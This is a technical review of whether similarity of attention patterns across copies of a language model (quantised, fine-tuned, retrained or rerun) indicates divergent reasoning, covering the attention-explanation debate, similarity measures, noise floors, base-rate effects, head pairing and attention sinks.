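# Attention-pattern similarity across copies of a language model as a sign of divergent reasoning

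## What attention patterns, model copies and divergent reasoning are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models are transformers, an architecture from 2017 built around attention, a computation that lets the model draw on information from earlier positions as it processes each position in a text. Each unit that performs attention produces a table of numbers, called the attention pattern, showing how heavily every position drew on every earlier one. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can extract these tables and compare them.

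Several copies of one model are often in use at once. A company may serve a compressed version beside the original or fine-tune one model for several jobs, and a user may ask the same question five times. The question is whether different attention patterns on the same prompt show that the copies reason differently, and whether matching patterns show that they reason alike. No published study appears to test this whole question directly, so the evidence comes from related work on compression, retraining, fine-tuning, numerical noise and the tracing of mechanisms inside models.

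### How a head produces its pattern

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for how a transformer generates text. The model starts with the prefix, which is all the tokens so far, both prompt and generated text. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A separate procedure then draws a token using these probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats. The sampling temperature, a number that controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn, is part of that procedure, so changing it doesn't affect the computation in the layers as long as the prefix stays the same.

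Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream after any layer as the original token vector plus everything the attention parts and MLPs have added so far. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights and attention pattern. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with its own set of heads, so a single prompt produces thousands of patterns.

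From the running vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked as rows, they form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score, and the scores give the attention pattern:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax exponentiates the entries of each row and divides them by their sum, so every row of $A$ sums to 1. Before the softmax, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to $-\infty$, which gives those positions a weight of zero. This prevents the model from using tokens it has yet to predict.

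Suppose the third token of a text has scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the first, second and third positions. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and the row of $A$ comes to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. More weight on one position always means less on the others. (In many heads the first token takes a large share whatever the text is about, an effect called the attention sink.)

The head then mixes the values according to the pattern and multiplies the result by a learned output matrix $W_O$:

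$$\text{head output} = A\,V\,W_O$$

$A$ records where the head draws information from, and the values determine what information it draws. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the two "completely separable". In the example, the head passes on $0.67v_1 + 0.09v_2 + 0.24v_3$, and the weights don't constrain the value vectors. So two copies can have exactly the same pattern and move different content. Conversely, if the three value vectors are nearly equal, very different weights give nearly the same output.

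A head's attention pattern and the information it moves are separable but still related, because queries, keys and values all come from the same residual stream. A change in what an early head or MLP adds to that stream can therefore alter the patterns of later heads, which is why comparing patterns might reveal divergent reasoning.

An attention pattern can matter to a model's output and still leave out most of the reasoning behind it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The model predicted "Sally", and its heads attended to the earlier "Sally". The researchers did not consider this an explanation, because it doesn't show why the heads attended to that token. When they broke down the attention scores, they found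 heads that responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-or-uncle signal from the keys made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

### What counts as a copy

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data. The copies compared in this literature part ways at different stages of that recipe:

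- The same weights run again. The network is identical, and any difference comes from the random draw of tokens or from rounding in the hardware's arithmetic.
- A quantised copy. Engineers take the finished weights and store them in fewer bits, which shifts them slightly or, at very low precision, severely.
- A fine-tuned copy. Training continues from the finished weights on new data.
- A copy retrained from another seed. The architecture and data are the same, but training starts from different random weights.

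In every copy except the retrained one, the fifth head of layer 12 has an obvious counterpart in the original. In the retrained copy it has no obvious counterpart, because the copy was trained separately and, as Trott points out, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. Researchers therefore have to decide which heads to pair before they can compare patterns, and that decision is already a judgement about similarity.

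The two copies must also process the same text. Once they generate different tokens, later rows of their attention patterns no longer correspond to the same prefix. Researchers avoid this by teacher forcing, which means feeding both copies the same fixed text. They then compare the patterns position by position.

### Output, attention and mechanism

Copies can differ in the text they produce, in their attention patterns, or in the causal mechanism that leads to the answer. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) separates functional measures, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare internal activations, and warns that each gives only a partial view. Attention patterns are also internal, but extracting them does not establish a mechanism because it involves no intervention on the model. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation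 of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, and a circuit is a set of connected components that describes the mechanism. To establish a mechanism, researchers remove or neutralise a component (ablation), or replace an internal state in one run with the state from another (patching), and see whether the answer changes.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines models that carry out intermediate steps as internal vectors, or "latent thoughts", instead of in words. On arithmetic problems, every model tested placed considerable attention weight on these thoughts when it produced its answer. The paper gives this result as an example of an epiphenomenal pattern, one that accompanies a computation without explaining it, even though it looks like evidence that the models were using the thoughts.

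In other cases the pattern is part of the mechanism. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads linked the colour to the fruit and the model answered "Yes". When they asked whether a banana is red, a different set linked the two and the model answered "No". They then went back to the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, suppressing "yellow" and injecting "red". Attention fell in the first set and rose in the second, and the answer changed to "No". The attention pattern alone is not enough to tell which of the two cases applies.

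"Divergent reasoning" here means that copies differ in their causal mechanisms in a way that matters to how they reach the answer. The difference has to matter because any change of weights alters the mechanism a little. If every head in a quantised copy does the same job as before with slightly different numbers, the copy is not reasoning differently in any interesting sense. It is harder to decide how coarsely to describe the mechanism, and researchers still disagree about this even for one small arithmetic task.

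In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, wrapping round as on a clock face with 59 hours. One network had ordinary learned attention, and the other had constant attention, the same for every input. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but the paper concluded that they used different algorithms. The network with learned attention added the two angles (the "Clock"). The network with constant attention averaged the two points and worked out which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in (the "Pizza"). A midpoint near the centre is hard to place, so the Pizza's score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers lie. The constant-attention network showed this dependence, measuring 0.17 on a scale from 0 (full dependence on distance) to 1 (none), while the learned-attention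 network measured 0.85.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accepted that the low-level circuits could differ but argued that both carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. They compare this to two programmers implementing the same standard search algorithm with different data structures. Later that year, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original trained networks and examined neurons in groups instead of singly. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same disc. On their account, the Clock does not arise naturally in practice,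 and the two networks use the same algorithm despite completely different attention.

We therefore can't say whether those two networks reason differently without first choosing a level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two models as sharing an interpretation only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva also designed six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting. They generated 100 transformers to implement each one, so the procedure each model uses is known. All 600 were more than 96% accurate. A similarity score derived from the models' internal representations averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones, so divergence can come in degrees.

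Outputs and computation can match or differ in any combination:

| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Same output** | The same weights run twice on one prefix, taking the likeliest token each time | The 600 transformers of Sun and Toneva detect rearrangements by six procedures |
| **Different output** | One model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and two random draws disagree | Haiku answers "Yes" normally and "No" after Kamath and colleagues alter the inputs to its attention |

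Comparing outputs misses the upper right cell and gives a false positive in the lower left one. The lower left case lasts for only one token, because once the two runs sample different tokens, they compute on different prefixes.

### What would make the signal usable

A measured difference means little unless it exceeds the noise floor, the difference between copies known to compute the same thing. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argue that a measure should respond to changes that affect function and ignore changes that do not. They tested measures of internal representations, not of attention. Their detection threshold was the typical distance between networks trained from different seeds. They then deleted components of the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the least important, until the distance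 crossed that threshold. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score, this took deleting 97% of the components. By that point, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier reading the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Another measure crossed the threshold sooner, but it rated the layer 7s of two differently seeded networks as further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same network.

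The choice of floor also matters. Networks trained from different seeds are not known to compute the same thing, so using them may set the floor too high. Reruns of identical weights on an identical prefix are a safer reference, but they differ so little that almost any change to the weights is likely to produce a larger difference.

To be useful, attention similarity must also outperform a plain comparison of outputs, which takes less compute and, if only the text is compared, needs no access to the model's internals. Attention differences that appear only when the answers already differ provide no extra warning. A fair test would need copies known to reach the same answers in different ways, and an attention measure would have to tell them apart. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for representational similarity measures, includes a similar test of whether a measure can distinguish models that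 rely on different features of their input.

Then there are false alarms. Take 10,000 prompts and suppose that two copies truly diverge on 200 of them. A detector catches 80% of the divergent cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 160 true alarms and 980 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are right. In general, with a base rate $b$, a catch rate $c$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

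$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}$$

Raising the catch rate to 100% would lift that share only to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would lift it to 62%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, where the false alarm rate limits performance.

The share of correct flags can be lower in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect fabricated citations. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer fabrications, but 9.3% of its flags are correct because it flags far fewer genuine citations.

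The 2% divergence rate in the worked example is an assumption, and the real rate surely varies with the kind of copy. If a severely quantised model diverged from the original on 20% of prompts, two out of three of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

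## Three views on whether attention similarity is a usable signal

Since 2019 researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's output, but almost always about one model at a time. They have discussed much less what a difference in attention between two copies means, so the three views here are partly reconstructed from work on related questions. On the routing view, copies that reason differently should also attend differently, which makes attention a good signal. On the sceptical view, attention and reasoning are too loosely connected for attention to be a good signal. On the more modest screening view, attention can help pick out prompts that deserve a closer look, provided the comparison meets certain conditions.

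### The routing view

This view starts from the fact that only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which must predict the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention heads therefore carry everything a model uses from the earlier text when it answers.

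Suppose a prompt gives a date for a meeting, later corrects it, and then asks when the meeting is. If one copy answers from the original date and another from the correction, they have to carry information to the end of the prompt from different positions, so some of their attention heads should have different patterns. A difference that starts in an early MLP can also alter the patterns of later heads.

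Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to quantised copies in *TopoQuant*. They argue that small errors in the query, key and value weights can shift attention while accuracy stays the same. They describe agreement with the original model's attention as "a sensitive indicator of behavioral drift". If they are right, attention could reveal a divergence before the answers do.

The argument has a gap, though, because the attention pattern doesn't determine the values a head moves. Both copies could attend equally to the two dates but extract a usable date from only one of them.

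### The sceptical view

A little algebra shows how loose the connection can be. At a given position, a head passes on the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value there. Suppose a copy has the same values but different weights $a'_j$. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the differences between them sum to 0, and we can subtract any fixed vector $c$ from every value without affecting the result:

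$$\text{change in the sum} = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(v_j - c)$$

A change in the attention pattern changes the head's output substantially only if the positions that gained weight hold different value vectors from the positions that lost it. If all the value vectors are nearly equal, even a complete rearrangement of the pattern barely changes the output.

Two copies can also give different answers when their attention patterns are identical. For example, if they differ only in the MLP of the last layer, each copy computes all its attention patterns before that MLP acts, so the patterns match in every head on the same prefix. Fine-tuning rarely changes just one component, but the example shows that a perfect match in attention doesn't prove that two copies reason alike.

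### The 2019 debate

The experimental case for scepticism goes back to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Most of their models were classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called the hidden state. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state a weight, and the model made its prediction from the weighted average. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital notes, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

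"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. It compares attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the BiLSTM, the correlation averaged 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

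Jain and Wallace also reasoned that changing the attention weights should change the prediction. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste", but randomly shuffling the weights changed its output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched, one text at a time, for weights as far as possible from the original ones that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. For the negative review, they found weights concentrated on "was" that gave essentially the same prediction. Many texts in their datasets had alternative weights with a JSD close to the maximum.

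Hospital notes from diabetic patients were an exception. A few words in such a note reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that a trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights their search had found.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) centred their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on this last point. The search had set the attention weights for each text freely, independent of the rest of the model. A real model computes its weights for every text with the same parameters, and nobody had shown that a trained model could produce such different attention and still make the same predictions. They also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

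Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the BiLSTM and proposed stricter tests on six of the classification datasets. They first retrained it with all attention weights equal. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, only from 96.4 to 96.0 out of 100. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 77.5 to 70.6. Attention can't explain much when a model scores almost as well without learned weights, so they set aside the news articles and the newsgroup posts.

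They then trained eight models from different random seeds to measure how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it, an early estimate of the noise floor. Attention patterns were surprisingly stable on short sentences from film reviews, but varied widely between seeds on notes from patients without diabetes. The very different attention weights that Jain and Wallace had found on those notes were therefore less remarkable than they had seemed.

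In the test most relevant to copies, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a single adversarial model to match the original's predictions on every text while moving its attention away from the original's. On the four remaining datasets, the adversaries' attention had an average JSD of 0.58 to 0.74 bits from the original's. Their predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and their F1 scores were about the same. So a copy can have very different attention and nearly the same outputs. However, when they trained a model to imitate the predictions without training its attention to differ, the average JSD was only 0.06 to 0.14 bits. Most of the distance came from deliberately training the attention to differ, which developers don't normally do when they compress or fine-tune a model.

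Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On the IMDB reviews, it scored 86.3 with equal weights, 90.5 with weights from the original BiLSTM and 70.0 with weights from an adversary. The original attention, unlike the adversary's, had picked out words that were useful even to another model. On notes from anaemia patients, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter also conceded that adversarial attention exists and that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful account of a prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after altering the weights in trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of inputs but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

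Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained why the BiLSTM's predictions had survived so much tampering. The last step of these classifiers is linear, so the model's score before its conversion to a probability is

$$p = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$ and $p_i$ is the score the model would give if all its attention were on that word. A BiLSTM spreads information along the whole text, and in their example nearly every hidden state, even at a neutral word, led to the final answer by itself. If all the $p_i$ are equal, the weights make no difference. Tutek and Šnajder then added a training penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. On the IMDB reviews the F1 score hardly moved, from 88.3 to 87.1, but replacing the learned attention with equal weights now cost 56.2 points instead of 10.0. How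 much attention matters therefore depends on how much mixing the rest of the network does.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether the highest attention weights go to the hidden states that carry the most information about the output. For additive attention, which was used in the main 2019 results, the rank agreement between weight and information averaged 0.80, where 1 is perfect. For a simplified version of the dot-product attention in transformers, it was 0.45. When they repeated the trained-adversary test, the agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.09, so even a model trained to attend elsewhere attended to states that were informative in that model. This suggests that its unusual attention reflected a real difference in where it got its evidence. However, hidden states already mix information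 from several words, so the result doesn't identify which words mattered.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Shuffling attention had little effect on these classifiers because the BiLSTM also carried information between positions. A transformer carries it only through attention, so the most striking results of 2019 shouldn't carry over directly. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tested this by shuffling the attention weights of more and more layers. The performance of recurrent models that classified a single text barely changed, but models built on self-attention got substantially worse at single-text classification, tasks with pairs of texts, and translation.

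*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, reports that in the same experiments, attention agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement when a task involved two texts, but not when it involved one. A prompt with a document and a question about it looks more like the two-text case.

Depth, though, restores some of the freedom to change attention weights without changing the output. By the later layers of a transformer, each position already holds information from many others, much as a BiLSTM's hidden states do, so a late head may be able to get the same information from several positions. A preliminary experiment by Tutek and Šnajder gives some support for this. On the IMDB reviews, switching to equal attention weights lowered the score by 10.0 points with one recurrent layer beneath the attention, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three.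 In a transformer, however, the earlier mixing also goes through attention, so the 2019 results are a better guide to single late heads than to the whole model.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that intervened on transformers themselves. It targeted articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which might help a model carry context along a sentence. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention score of every such token, in every head and layer, before the softmax. At the strongest setting, this raised average attention to these tokens by 16–24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B got no better at using context. OPT-1.3B improved over short distances but got worse over longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, though that result comes from only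 two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

That supports the sceptical view, but only for averages. Applying the same push to every head could hide opposite effects in different heads. The researchers also confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern longer distances.

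Their weaker argument is that the rate at which attention falls off with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen from its level at five tokens by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. The models ranked the correct name above three distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively, so retrieval was better where attention fell less. But with only three models, which also differ in size and training, we can't tell whether the rate predicts retrieval.

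### The screening view

The best evidence that attention contains usable information about transformers comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to know which parts of a prompt influence an answer. The direct method is to remove parts of the prompt and rerun the model, which takes dozens of runs for each answer. Averaging attention over all heads is much cheaper, but it was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learned a coefficient for each head:

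$$\text{influence of } s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to part $s$ of the prompt, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ reflects how well that head's attention predicts the effect of removing $s$. Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 runs of the model, 32 for each of 2,000 prompts, with random parts of the prompt removed each time. The method could then analyse a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, as accurately as methods that need at least 32 runs. It worked on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

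A screen for divergent copies could likewise give more weight to heads whose attention has proved informative. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't compare copies, and coefficients learned on one model may not hold for a fine-tuned version of it.

The screening view requires that the copies process identical text, that the difference exceed a noise floor, and that a causal test confirm any divergence that matters. The causal test is needed because, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, attention weights alone can't establish causality.

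Under these conditions, a high rate of false alarms does less harm. In the earlier worked example, only 14% of the alarms were correct. But used as a screen, the same detector would cut the number of prompts needing causal testing from 10,000 to 1,140, and those would include 160 of the 200 divergent cases.

The other 40 cases would never reach the causal test. A screen based on attention therefore can't show that two copies reason alike, and it will miss the divergences that sceptics point to, in which the computation changes but the attention pattern stays the same. It is also worth using only if it catches divergences that a comparison of next-token probabilities would miss.

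### Where the views part

Five disagreements remain, and evidence could narrow each of them:

- How to measure the difference between two patterns. Averaging over heads can bury a change in the few heads that matter, so a weak result may reflect the measure and not attention itself.
- Where to set the noise floor. Reruns of the same weights give a much lower floor than copies trained from other seeds.
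- Whether differences in attention track differences in behaviour. On the routing view, copies whose attention has moved further should also behave more differently. Sceptics can point to the trained adversaries, whose attention moved a long way while their predictions stayed put.
- Which layers count. If later layers can collect the same information from many positions, a change in a late pattern may mean less than an equally large change early on.
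- Whether routing determines computation. If two copies can draw on the same words and do different things with them, even a perfect record of where information came from would miss the divergence.

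## How two attention patterns are compared, and how the measure can mislead

When two copies read the same 500-token text, each attention head produces one 500-row table per copy. Researchers have to reduce the difference between the two tables to a number. The same patterns can look nearly identical under one reasonable measure and nearly unrelated under another.

### Five common measures

Let $A$ and $B$ be the attention patterns of the same head in the two copies, and let $p$ and $q$ be their rows for the same position in the text.

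Cosine similarity flattens each pattern into one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 0, when the two patterns have no weight in the same positions, to 1, when they are identical. Rows with concentrated attention dominate the score. A row with all its weight on one token adds 1 to the sum of squares, while a row spread evenly over 50 tokens adds only 0.02, so the score can miss changes in heads that gather information broadly. Short prompts also inflate the score, because the first token can attend only to itself, which makes the first row the same in every copy.

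Frobenius distance subtracts one pattern from the other, entry by entry:

$$\lVert A-B\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij}(A_{ij}-B_{ij})^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical patterns and tends to grow with the number of rows, so distances from prompts of different lengths aren't directly comparable. It also doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so moving 0.2 of the weight from "Paris" to the comma after it counts as much as moving that weight to "London".

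Row-wise Pearson correlation compares the two rows after subtracting their mean, which is always $1/n$ for a row over $n$ tokens:

$$r(p,q) = \frac{\sum_j (p_j-\frac1n)(q_j-\frac1n)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j-\frac1n)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (q_j-\frac1n)^2}}$$

The correlation between two rows of attention weights runs from −1 to 1 and does not measure how selective a head is. The rows (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05) have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the gap between the first and last weights is four times as large in the second row.

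Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each row with the average of the two, $m = \frac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac12\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

Each term is multiplied by an attention weight, so changes among tokens with tiny weights barely register.

Top-$k$ overlap keeps only the $k$ tokens with the largest weights in each row, as sets $S_p$ and $S_q$, and divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either:

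$$\mathrm{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_p\cap S_q|}{|S_p\cup S_q|}$$

Rababah and colleagues use $k=1$ and $k=3$ for their quantised copies. With $k=3$, the score for a row can only be 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0. If the third and fourth tokens have weights of 0.101 and 0.100, a trivial change can swap them and halve the score. But the top token's weight can fall from 0.6 to 0.3 without affecting the score, as long as the same three tokens have the highest weights.

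The level of detail at which two attention maps are compared affects their measured similarity as much as the formula does. In *SlimKV*, a paper on reducing the memory that models need for long texts, Teng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the position information from the keys of ordinary tokens and compared averaged attention maps before and after. The Pearson correlation between individual weights was 0.76, but it rose to 0.89 when they first averaged neighbouring weights into coarse blocks. When they compared only how much attention went to each distance, regardless of the tokens there, the JSD was 0.006, close to a perfect match. They left out the entries that the causal mask sets to zero. Including those entries would have raised the correlation further, because both maps have zeros in the same places.

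### What averaging can hide

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 patterns per prompt. If one head moves all its attention to a different token and nothing else changes, the JSD for that head is 1 bit, but the mean over all heads is about 0.001 bits.

Averaging the patterns themselves before comparing them is riskier, because differences can cancel. Suppose one head attends to a date and another to a name, and the two heads swap roles in the second copy. Their average pattern is the same in both copies, although each head has changed completely. Rababah and colleagues take the attention row for the last token of the prompt, average it over all the heads in a layer, exclude special tokens and the last token itself, and then find the top tokens. Two copies can therefore have a high overlap on this measure even when their individual heads differ greatly.

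A single head can be decisive. The method in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected different heads for different orderings of the evidence. For one ordering, it selected a single head, in layer 10, with all five random seeds. For another, it selected twelve other heads. So researchers can't use one list of important heads for every prompt.

Averaging over rows can also hide an important difference, because the position where a model produces its answer may be one row in 500. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) avoids this by measuring JSD only at the last token of the prompt's subject. It also reports entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread across a row. Entropy alone would miss a quantised model that concentrates its attention on the wrong token.

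Averages over prompts don't suit a screening tool at all, since it needs a score for each prompt.

Reporting the most-changed head instead of the average introduces a different bias. The largest of 1,024 noisy differences will be fairly large even if nothing important has changed. The noise floor therefore also has to be a maximum over all the heads.

### Which heads to pair

Researchers can match attention heads by index when they compare a model with its quantised or fine-tuned copy, but not with a copy trained separately, where the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 7, along with all their weights, does not change the model's behaviour. Comparing heads by index after such a swap would show large differences between two models that compute the same thing.

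The usual solution is best-match pairing. Researchers compare each head $i$ in one copy with every candidate $j$ in the other and keep the highest similarity:

$$s_i = \max_j\, \mathrm{sim}(A_i, B_j)$$

Matching each head to its most similar candidate raises the score even when no head has a true counterpart. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 12 independent candidates would then average about 0.66, and the best of 144 about 0.76. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), a study of retrained models, reports slightly higher scores when matches could come from any layer, "simply due to the larger candidate pool".

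Best-match pairing can also pair several heads in one copy with the same head in the other. If every head in the first copy attends to the previous token but only one head in the second does, every head in the first copy has a perfect match, while most heads in the second have none. Researchers can compute the score in both directions or require a one-to-one assignment.

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) show how much the method of pairing can affect a conclusion. They ran two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, three early transformer language models, on a standard collection of English text and compared every layer with every other, within and between models. One set of measures found the best match for each head, by Frobenius distance, Pearson correlation or JSD, and averaged the results over the layer. Another set combined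 all the heads in a layer and compared whole layers, for example with CKA.

Layers from different models looked more alike under best-match JSD than under CKA. Wu and colleagues concluded that different models contain individual heads that behave similarly, although their full sets of heads differ. That is plausible, but best-match pairing is biased toward high similarity, which would also make the layers look more alike under JSD.

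They also compared BERT and XLNet with versions fine-tuned on four tasks, including judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Attention changed more in the top layers than in the bottom layers. Separately, they kept the bottom six layers fixed during fine-tuning, and both models did at least as well on the sentiment task as when all the layers could change. This suggests that the small changes in the lower layers weren't needed for that task. But the attention comparison paired each fine-tuned head with its best match in the original model, even though its actual counterpart was known. If a head had come to resemble its counterpart's neighbour, it would have been paired with that neighbour and the measured change would have been small.

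One correction for the bias is to measure how high the score goes by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns internal representations and not attention, shuffles which input in one model corresponds to which input in the other and recomputes the similarity many times. It takes a high value from the shuffled scores as a threshold $\tau$ and rescales the observed score $s$, for a measure whose maximum is 1:

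$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes its score from the best-matching pair of layers. It searches for the best pair again after every shuffle, because the threshold would otherwise be too low.

Calibration by shuffling could also work for attention if the prompts had equal lengths, but it would detect only agreement that depends on the particular text. Two heads that always attend to the previous token match just as well after the shuffle, so their agreement would not count even though they do the same thing.

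### Attention sinks

Much of the agreement between attention patterns comes from attention sinks and is unrelated to the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average over a 64-token text. By that definition, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL had one, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Turning LLaMA3-8B into a chat model barely changed its figure, which was still 91% when the input was random tokens. Two copies can therefore have very similar patterns on a text that gives them nothing to reason about.

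The softmax is at least part of the cause of attention sinks. Every row has to sum to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. Gu and colleagues found that the value vectors of LLaMA3-8B's first token are much shorter than those of other tokens, so the weight placed there adds little to the output. No sinks appeared when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1.

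The components that produce attention sinks vary between architectures. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies a set of them in GPT-2-style models, but each one is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Sinks are also hard to remove by changing the design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes giving heads a separate, learned place to put unused attention, which absorbed most of the weight in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

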